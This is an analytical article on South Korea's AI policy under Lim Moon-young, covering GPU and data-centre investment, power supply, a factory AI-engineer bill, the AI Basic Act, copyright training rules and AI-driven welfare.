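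Lim has consistently wanted the state to spend more. He blamed Korea's weak infrastructure on two decades of underinvestment, and in a speech on 18 December 2025 he listed "bold, proactive investments" among the new government's achievements, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Im Moonyoung* (2025). The state has budgeted accordingly. Choi objects to how the ministry tracks the money. By the end of August it had recorded 79.8 per cent of the 2026 GPU programme as spent. Half the contract price had gone to the cloud companies as an advance in July, and a state agency was holding the rest of that sum for later payments. Five weeks after that, barely a quarter of the chips were in the country.

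### Can Lim's power plan work?

Lim's slogan for solving the power problem is "Gyeong-su, hyang-san", meaning data in the capital region and computing in the provinces. Under this plan, people and companies around Seoul will keep producing most of the data, but large training centers, which use enormous amounts of electricity, should go where power is plentiful. Centers for inference, meaning running a finished model to answer users, should stay in cities when users need answers in real time, but the government should keep these centers from multiplying unchecked. Lim pointed to China, which processes data from its eastern cities in western regions with more power.

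The computing center in Haenam fits the plan well because the area has land and renewable energy. The argument for training AI models there is strong, since a training run takes weeks or months and sending the data a few hundred kilometres makes no difference to the developer.

The argument for keeping inference in the cities is weaker in a country as small as South Korea. A signal takes a few milliseconds to travel from Seoul to Haenam and back through fibre, while a chatbot often takes seconds to write its answer. Being close matters more for robots and vehicles that have to react instantly, but many of Korea's factories are outside the capital region.

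How much power the 260,000 GPUs would need depends on the model. DigitalToday says Nvidia's older H200 draws up to 700 watts, not counting cooling, and that the B200 needs more. Nvidia rates a server with eight B200s at about 14.3 kilowatts.

1. Per chip, that is about 1.8 kilowatts, including the server's other parts.
2. Adding 30 per cent for cooling and other losses, which is an assumption, gives about 2.3 kilowatts.
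3. For 260,000 chips, that makes about 600 megawatts.
4. Running flat out all year, they would use about 5.3 terawatt-hours (TWh).

Korea's data centers used a total of 5 TWh in 2023, according to 최 (2026), in *AI 데이터센터, 전력 더 끌어오기보다 '덜 쓰기'로⋯구글·엔비디아 20여개사 연합*. The new GPUs could therefore double that figure, but they would still need less than one per cent of the roughly 600 TWh Korea generates a year. This estimate of the GPUs' consumption is on the high side for B200s, since real chips are idle part of the time, and too low if companies buy mostly newer models that use more power. Either way, Korea can generate enough electricity for Lim's 260,000 GPUs, but getting it to the right place is difficult.

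In June 2026 the government backed 18.4 gigawatts of AI data centers, about thirty times the estimated power demand of the 260,000 GPUs. Han (2026), in *Pouring 1,000 trillion into the 'heart of AI'*, valued the package that includes these centers at 1,000 trillion won. At full load the centers would use around 160 TWh a year, over a quarter of the electricity Korea now generates. The Korea Energy Economics Institute expects all Korean data centers to use 65 TWh in 2060, or 135 TWh if AI spreads faster. Either these forecasts are far too low or companies will not build most of the centers by the 2035 target.

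The government is using permits to push data centers out of the capital region. Before building a large facility, a developer must pass an assessment of whether the local grid can supply it. On 16 November 2026, the pass mark for data centers around Seoul rose from 70 points to 75. 이준희 (2026) reports in *데이터센터 수도권 진입장벽 더 높인다* that the new mark also applies to applications that were still awaiting a decision, and that the industry complained it was unfair to single out one kind of business.

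Most data center applications are already for sites outside the capital region, as Lim wants. During the scheme's trial period, the energy ministry counted 64 cases there, with 7 gigawatts of demand, against 28 cases and 1.9 gigawatts inside the capital region. As 정승필 pointed out in *[월드아이] AI 데이터센터 전력 대책⋯한·미·일의 차이* (2026), nobody knows how many of them will lead to construction. A region can have plenty of power stations and still lack the lines and substations to deliver the power, and new lines take years of land purchases, permits and talks with residents. Japan plans to steer data centers to sites next to existing power stations and substations. At a conference in Sejong on 30 November, Korean operators asked for a public list of areas with power to spare, according to 강 (2026), in *[데이터센터 서밋 in 충청] AI 데이터센터 구축 병목은 전력…“공급 여유 지역 공개해야”*.

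Data centers in cities meet a different kind of resistance. In Doksan-dong, in south-western Seoul, a developer is building one beside an apartment complex, and residents asked Newspim in November why their neighborhood had to take so many. Lim's plan would bring more of these disputes because it keeps inference centers close to people.

He also suggested using AI to match computing to the supply of electricity. A trial in December 2025 supports the idea on a small scale. Emerald AI, Nvidia and the British grid company National Grid ran a cluster of 96 GPUs for five days and sent it 22 requests to reduce its power use. In an emergency, the cluster cut its use by 30 per cent within 40 seconds while keeping its most important jobs running. Training suits this well because it can pause for an hour without affecting users. Matching computing to supply would ease the strain on the grid at peak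 times, but Haenam would still need its power lines.

### Will factories use it?

Lim sees manufacturing as Korea's best chance of a return on these investments. In the December speech, he said that competition was moving from the performance of models to how well industry uses them, and gave fewer factory defects as an example of a result that counts. He told AJP that the committee would put more emphasis on "physical AI" (AI that controls machines such as robots and vehicles) because Korea is strong in manufacturing.

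This argument has an advantage over the one for a Korean rival to OpenAI because Korea already has the factories, and they produce data that foreign AI companies can't easily collect. After the launch of a large data center in the industrial city of Ulsan, UNIST, a university there, published a column saying that without data, the country would have built a motorway for cars with no fuel.

His first bill as a lawmaker deals with a shortage of people. Small manufacturers often have experienced workers who know why a machine produces bad parts, but nobody who can turn that knowledge into software. Young people with AI training rarely get the chance to work in a factory. The bill, nicknamed "K-FDE", would bring these two groups together. FDE stands for "forward-deployed engineer", a role associated with the American software company Palantir, which sends engineers to work at a customer's site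 and build a system around the customer's problem.

Lim and his co-sponsors, 15 lawmakers in all, submitted it on 18 August 2026 as an amendment to the Industrial Digital Transformation Promotion Act. 남 (2026), in *"팔란티어 FDE 모델 벤치마킹"…임문영 의원, 산업 AI 전환 지원법 대표 발의*, sets out its main provisions:

- A new Article 18-2 would let the government place young industrial AI specialists in small and mid-sized companies to work alongside skilled staff.
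- The government could pay all or part of the cost, within its budget.
- A presidential decree would settle who counts as a specialist, which companies qualify and how the support works.
- The law would take effect six months after promulgation.

The bill is well aimed, but it permits the spending without guaranteeing any. A graduate working alone in a car-parts factory may also lack the tested product and supporting colleagues that Palantir's engineers have. And an older worker has little reason to explain a lifetime's know-how to a system that might replace them, unless the company offers something in return.

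There is no public sign that the Assembly has voted on it. In October Lim launched a research group of 35 lawmakers, whose agenda includes AI in manufacturing. At the launch, Ha Jung-woo said he was worried about the gap between policies planned in the capital and what reaches regional industry, according to 남's *임문영 의원, 여야 35인과 '국회 AI 미래전환' 출범…산업AX·사회격차 해소 입법 추진* (2026).

The government may act before the bill becomes law. On 3 December, Edaily's *공장엔 AI 인력, 청년엔 경험...정부, 현장 배치 엔지니어 키운다* (2026) reported that the government would train engineers to work inside factories. The article opens with a parts maker who wants AI to spot defective products but can't find anyone who understands both the production line and the software. If ministries can already run such a programme, the bill would mainly give it a firmer legal basis and make it harder for a later government to drop.

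## How strictly should AI be regulated, and who should benefit from it?

Lim's factory bill would promote AI, and he wanted the AI Basic Act to do the same. In December 2025, a month before the Act took effect, AJP asked him about startups' fear that it would stifle innovation. Lim said that for now the Act should support the industry rather than regulate it.

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 with support from both main parties, and lawmakers say that 80 to 90 per cent of it promotes industry, according to Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. That part gives the government a legal basis for supporting research, training data, startups and data centers, and the rest puts duties on companies.

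### What does the AI Basic Act require?

Companies have the most obligations if they offer "high-impact AI", meaning AI used in fields where it can seriously affect people's lives or rights, such as healthcare, energy, transport, education and recruitment. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants must plan for the risks, protect users, put a person in charge of the system and be able to explain its results. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the company must keep records for five years and publish the main points on its website, leaving out trade secrets. A company that isn't sure whether its product counts as high-impact can ask the ministry, which has 30 days to answer and can take 30 more.

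The Act is less strict about whether the software discriminates, which is probably what applicants would care about most. High-impact companies only have to "make efforts" to assess the effects on people's basic rights, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*.

Companies that offer generative AI have to tell users in advance that they are using AI, and label its output. Inside an app, a logo or a notice on the screen is enough. Once a user downloads or shares a picture, it needs either a visible label or hidden data that software can read, and a realistic deepfake needs a mark that people can recognise. The draft decree exempts AI that a company uses only for its own work and services that are obviously AI.

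There are also safety duties for the most powerful AI. They apply only if a system meets every one of these conditions, as Digital Today reported when the Act took effect:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations).
- It uses state-of-the-art technology.
- It could broadly and seriously affect people's fundamental rights.

Its developer then has to identify, assess and reduce the risks and keep monitoring the system, as 윤 explains in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (2026).

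The 10²⁶ figure is a total for the whole training run. California uses the same threshold, while the EU's is ten times lower. Korean teams are unlikely to reach it soon on the chips the state lends them, which come to about 1,000 GPUs per team in the independent foundation model project. Nvidia's B200 can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format that developers often use for training. If a team gets 40 per cent of that in practice, which is an assumption, its chips together manage:

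1,000 × 0.4 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ = 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about three and a half years, but the project's third round lasts only five months. Less precise formats are faster, but not fast enough to finish in that time. With 10,000 B200s, that much computation would take about four months, so the government's planned frontier AI project could produce the first Korean models large enough for the safety duties. Until then, the duties mainly concern the largest foreign models.

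The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 35 million euros, roughly 2,000 times as much. The Korean government promised a grace period of at least one year, so it won't fine anyone before late January 2027. During that time it plans to investigate only in extreme cases, such as deaths or human rights violations.

### Does the "technology debt" justify waiting?

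Lim told AJP that AI policy should fit the stage a country has reached, rather than simply favor regulation or promotion. He said Korea was at a very early stage, without enough data centers or power, and called this a "technology debt" from 20 years of underinvestment. He thought the Act should help Korea catch up by getting infrastructure built quickly, and that regulation should not come first.

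AI is already widely used in Korea, where ChatGPT has millions of users, though the country may be at an early stage in building it. The Act's duties mostly concern use, and a shortage of data centers does not reduce the harm a wrong AI diagnosis does to a patient. Weakening the labelling rule would not get power lines built sooner either.

Lim's argument about the burden on small companies is better. If a startup with ten employees spends a month on compliance documents, it loses a month of work on its product, while a large foreign competitor can leave the documents to its lawyers. Early rules can also go out of date quickly because the field moves so fast. Both are good reasons to keep the duties light at first. But Lim did not say how anyone would know that Korea had repaid its debt, so his argument does not establish when stricter rules should begin.

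### Is the law too vague or too weak?

The light duties did not reassure startups. Lee notes that in a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, 98 per cent of 101 Korean AI startups did not feel ready to comply. The survey measured preparation, not the burden of complying, and the government had not yet finished the decree. But in July 2026, Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that companies were still asking what counted as high-impact AI.

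Larger companies have complaints too. In October the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes to the rules. It objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same regulation as AI for customers (박, 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의*). The draft decree had exempted internal AI from the notice and labeling requirements, so the complaint probably concerns the other duties.

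The grace period delays the fines but doesn't solve this problem, because a startup still has to decide what to build and what to promise its customers. The ministry has opened a support desk where companies can get confidential advice, even anonymously. This advice probably helps them more than another year without fines would.

*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (Min, 2025) made the opposite complaint, that the September 2025 draft of the decree left the law "largely an empty shell". The ministry could have added new fields to the list of high-risk AI but chose not to. A company that uses someone else's AI system has no further obligations if the developer has met its own. Foreign companies need a representative in Korea only if they are very large or have a great many Korean users. Min, a privacy counsel, expected real oversight to come from the country's privacy law,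 which a strong agency enforces.

Min was writing about a draft and expected a grace period of several years, whereas the ministry has so far promised at least one. The compute threshold is also less unusual than the comparison with Europe suggests, since California's is the same. But the law still has a low fine and a narrow scope. Lim and Min describe it in much the same way but disagree about whether its weakness is a fault.

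Civil society groups want much stronger protection. Several formed a coalition in March 2026, and Chang Yeo-kyung, who directs the Institute for Digital Rights, explained its case in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*. Chang objected that the National Human Rights Commission had no say in how the government would handle assessments of basic rights. Few members of the AI committee represented citizens or workers, and about 80 per cent of the committee were men. Chang believes AI policy should be social policy as well as industrial policy.

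Chang gave the example of care robots, which the AI Action Plan proposes putting in older people's homes. This would delay the move to a nursing home, save public money and help the robotics industry. Chang asked whether it would also improve the care, and said that the welfare ministry had too little influence to press the point.

The science ministry says it consulted civic groups on the decree, and the ministers of health, environment and labour have sat on the committee since September 2025, so these interests were not shut out altogether. Chang replies that consultation is often a formality when an industry-minded ministry leads the work. The science ministry does in fact lead far more of the Action Plan than any other ministry.

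Labels also do little for the victim of a deepfake. In January 2026 xAI's model Grok let people turn ordinary photos into sexual images. Lee points out that under the AI Basic Act, the company would have had to add a watermark or pay up to 30 million won. Korea's sexual violence law is much tougher, with up to five years in prison for making such images to distribute. This partly supports Lim's view that the Act needn't do all the regulating, as long as another law covers the harm.

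The human rights commission and the startups want very different things from the Act, but both say it is unclear. The commission warned that the decree's vagueness would probably leave gaps and loopholes. Clearer definitions would help both, but writing them and answering companies' questions takes staff. In October 2026 lawmaker Kim Sun-min found that all eight people handling high-impact AI at the National Information Society Agency had other duties, as 최 reported in *[2026 국감] 고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토* (2026). The agency's plan put this work at about 30 per cent of their time, equivalent to two or three full-time staff for the whole country. That is too few even for a law that mainly supports companies, as Lim wants. The agency's head promised to consider hiring more.

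### How do lawmakers want to change the Act?

An amendment that took effect on 21 July 2026 tells public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, and provides support for people at a disadvantage in using AI. Lawmakers submitted nine more bills between 22 June and 3 August. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, describes most of them:

| Lead sponsor | Party | What the bill would do |
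|---|---|---|
| Kim Sung-won | People Power | Let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety |
| Kim Hyun | Democratic | Make companies set limits on what AI agents may do, and manage the risks of connecting them to other systems |
| Chae Hyun-il | Democratic | Require security reviews and access controls when public bodies use AI |
| Jeon Jong-deok | Progressive | Count AI that assigns or manages workers as high-impact |
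| Lee Hoon-ki | Democratic | State in law that developers may train AI on non-personal data |
| Kim Woo-young | Democratic | Drop labels for minor edits such as colour correction |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | People Power | Make developers add machine-readable labels and service companies add visible ones |

Another bill would add children and teenagers to the groups the government must protect. Most of these bills would add duties or protections, and they come from both main parties, including Lim's own. Their sponsors evidently think Korea can regulate AI agents before it finishes its data centers. But submitting a bill is easy, and in early August seven of the nine were with the science committee and the other two were open for public comment.

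In November the National AI Strategy Committee decided that ministries should amend the Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). The government will still draft separate laws for defence and national security, because the Act doesn't cover them.

### Can developers use creative work before paying for it?

While Lim ran the committee, it also proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted works without asking the creators first. The proposal, which became known as "use first, compensate later", drew a backlash (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Gov't committee faces backlash after 'use first, settle later' AI data training proposal*). In January 2026 creators' and copyright groups rejected it in a joint statement, arguing that it would weaken creators' control over their work and harm Korea's cultural industries in the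 long run (Park, 2026, *South Korean creator, copyright groups oppose 'use first, pay later' stance*).

The committee held a two-hour public meeting with AI companies and rights holders on 15 January. The companies worried about losing time to competitors, and the rights holders wanted fair payment. The government aimed to revise the Copyright Act by the second quarter of the year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Industry and Copyright Holders at Odds*.

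On 26 February the government published examples of lawful and unlawful training. It classed news-summary services that take in whole articles as illegal because they can replace the originals, but it exempted some uses for data analysis, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI News-Summary Services That Swallow Entire Articles Deemed 'Illegal'*. The same day, Lim and the ministers of culture and science agreed to work together on new rules and on support for both industries.

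In March Lim told The Financial News that people had misunderstood the proposal, because it would not cover all works:

- If a market for a work exists, developers should sign contracts and pay reasonable compensation.
- If nobody knows who owns a work, or no market for it has formed, other rules would apply. Rights holders might, for example, be able to refuse.

A developer would clearly need a contract to use a newspaper archive, since publishers already sell access to theirs. Lim's approach is easiest to justify for an abandoned blog from 2006, because the developer may have nobody to ask. An illustrator's personal website is a harder case. Nobody has offered to license the pictures for AI training, so there may be no market, but the illustrator is easy to find and might well want payment.

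The proposal could also stop new markets from forming. Developers have little reason to pay for something they can use for free, and the lack of sales would seem to confirm that there was no market. A right to refuse helps only creators who learn about the training in time, because removing one person's work from a finished model is very difficult. Lim's distinction is sensible, but it depends on who decides whether a market exists and when. He left that open, though he did say that the rules needed social consensus.

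Rights holders were not persuaded. In *Text and Data Mining (TDM) exception for copyrighted works* (2026), a letter sent to Lim and a lawmaker's office on 14 May, two days after Lim left the committee, they asked the government not to introduce any new exception for AI training. The plan's wording helps to explain their concern. Salivio (2026), in *South Korea AI copyright plan sparks creator backlash*, quotes its call for "explicit exceptions under the Copyright Act" for collecting and analysing data from the web. The quoted passage doesn't include Lim's restriction to works without a market.

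### How would everyone share in the benefits?

The Lee government calls its social aim the "AI basic society" (AI 기본사회), meaning that everyone should share in what AI makes possible. Lim explained it to AJP with the phrase "knowledge inflation". He didn't spell out the metaphor, but he worried that advanced knowledge would go only to people who can afford expensive subscriptions. He compared the government's aim with King Sejong's creation of Hangul, the Korean alphabet, which let ordinary people read and write.

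Lim thought vouchers for AI services were not enough. He suggested that the government offer startups and small businesses basic AI models for free or at low cost. A restaurant owner could then upload sales figures, have AI file taxes and track health certificates, and ask what to add to the menu for customers in their forties.

But the restaurant owner needs a finished program that fits the tax office's forms, and someone to take responsibility for mistakes. Open-weight models are already free, but each question costs money to answer. Lim's idea could also hinder the Korean OpenAI he hopes for, since a company can't easily sell what the government gives away. The state could avoid this by paying Korean companies to provide the service, which would bring them customers. Lim didn't say whether he had that in mind.

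Lim's proposal for welfare is more radical. He told The Financial News that the state already uses people's data to collect taxes and call them up for military service, yet they have to apply for each benefit. He wanted AI to find people who qualify and provide the benefit without an application unless they opted out, starting with welfare and vulnerable groups.

This could do a lot of good, because someone who has just lost a job or is caring for a sick parent may not know which benefits exist, and others are too ashamed to ask. But to find them, the state has to search the data of many people who need no help. Opting out is also a weak form of consent, because someone who never hears about a benefit may never hear about the data search either. The state could use the data only to tell people that they seem to qualify, then pay them if they agree. That would give them more control over the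 payment, but the search would be just as broad.

Lim acknowledged that the government would need people's personal data and that social consensus had to come first. He said a 2025 fire at a government data center in Daejeon had damaged trust in how the state runs its systems. His committee proposed stricter safety standards and moving sensitive data to private cloud services. The move might protect the data from another fire, but would also give private companies a role in looking after it.

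The software could also mistakenly overlook someone who has stopped expecting to apply, and that person may never find out. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*, Chang warns that people are less aware of the risks from AI they don't see, including in welfare and public administration. Such a system would need human oversight and a way to appeal, however strictly the Act regulates private companies.

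As a lawmaker, Lim has returned to who benefits from AI. The parliamentary research group he launched on 26 October 2026, called National Assembly AI Future Transition (국회 AI 미래전환), has 11 full and 24 associate members, including independents and members of the Democratic and Rebuilding Korea parties. Lim said that AI could raise productivity but also widen gaps between companies, regions and social classes, according to 남. The group plans to study changes in work, education and welfare, hear from unions and civil society as well as industry, and then turn its findings into laws.

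The group's other main aim is to build a Korean "full-stack" AI industry, from chips to services, and industry got more attention at the launch. Two of the three outside speakers Nam describes talked about linking AI to factories and exporting the results. The third, Geum Min, from a committee on the basic society, spoke about social gaps. Lim's first bill, on AI specialists in factories, was also industrial policy. The group is only weeks old, so it is too early to say whether it will produce laws that share the gains more widely.

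### What has Lim said about AI safety?

Lim has said much more in public about the benefits of AI than about its dangers. He came closest to discussing the dangers at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 3 February 2026, in a speech on Korea's democracy and its AI transition. He called AI a turning point as great as the invention of writing. According to Digital Today, he promised that Korea would bring AI into every industry on the basis of "AI ethical norms that safeguard democratic values". The report does not explain what those norms would require.

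The next day Lim met Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI. They agreed that their countries would respond together to the security and ethical problems raised by Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Lim had told AJP that he wanted to ask how democracy and social systems should change in the AI era, but he didn't suggest an answer.

Lim does not appear to have spoken publicly about people losing control of AI or about the Korean AI Safety Institute, which the government opened in November 2024. However, Korean coverage of him is scattered, so he may have discussed either one.

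Others in Korean AI policy have been more explicit. After American AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, the committee held a seminar on the issue. Lim's successor, Ha Jung-woo, said that Korea had to have safe frontier AI of its own. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, wanted Korea to catch up before it considered slowing down. Choi Dae-seon of Soongsil University argued that the Act's categories (high-impact AI and a compute threshold) were not enough to manage the risks of such general and unpredictable systems, according to 서 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"*.

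Kim Myung-joo, the AI Safety Institute's director, warned in November that the risks were only beginning and that people who don't use AI could be harmed too. Kim wanted a place where the public could take new worries about AI, as 김 reported in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026). In December Jeon Chang-bae, head of the International Association for AI Ethics, went further and called for a national control tower for safety. Jeon said that Korea regulates AI less than the United States or China does, as 박 reported in *"한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해…안전 고민하는 컨트롤타워 세워야"* (2026). Korea has a general AI law, but a fine of 30 million won is small compared with the US government's order in June that took two of Anthropic's models off the market.
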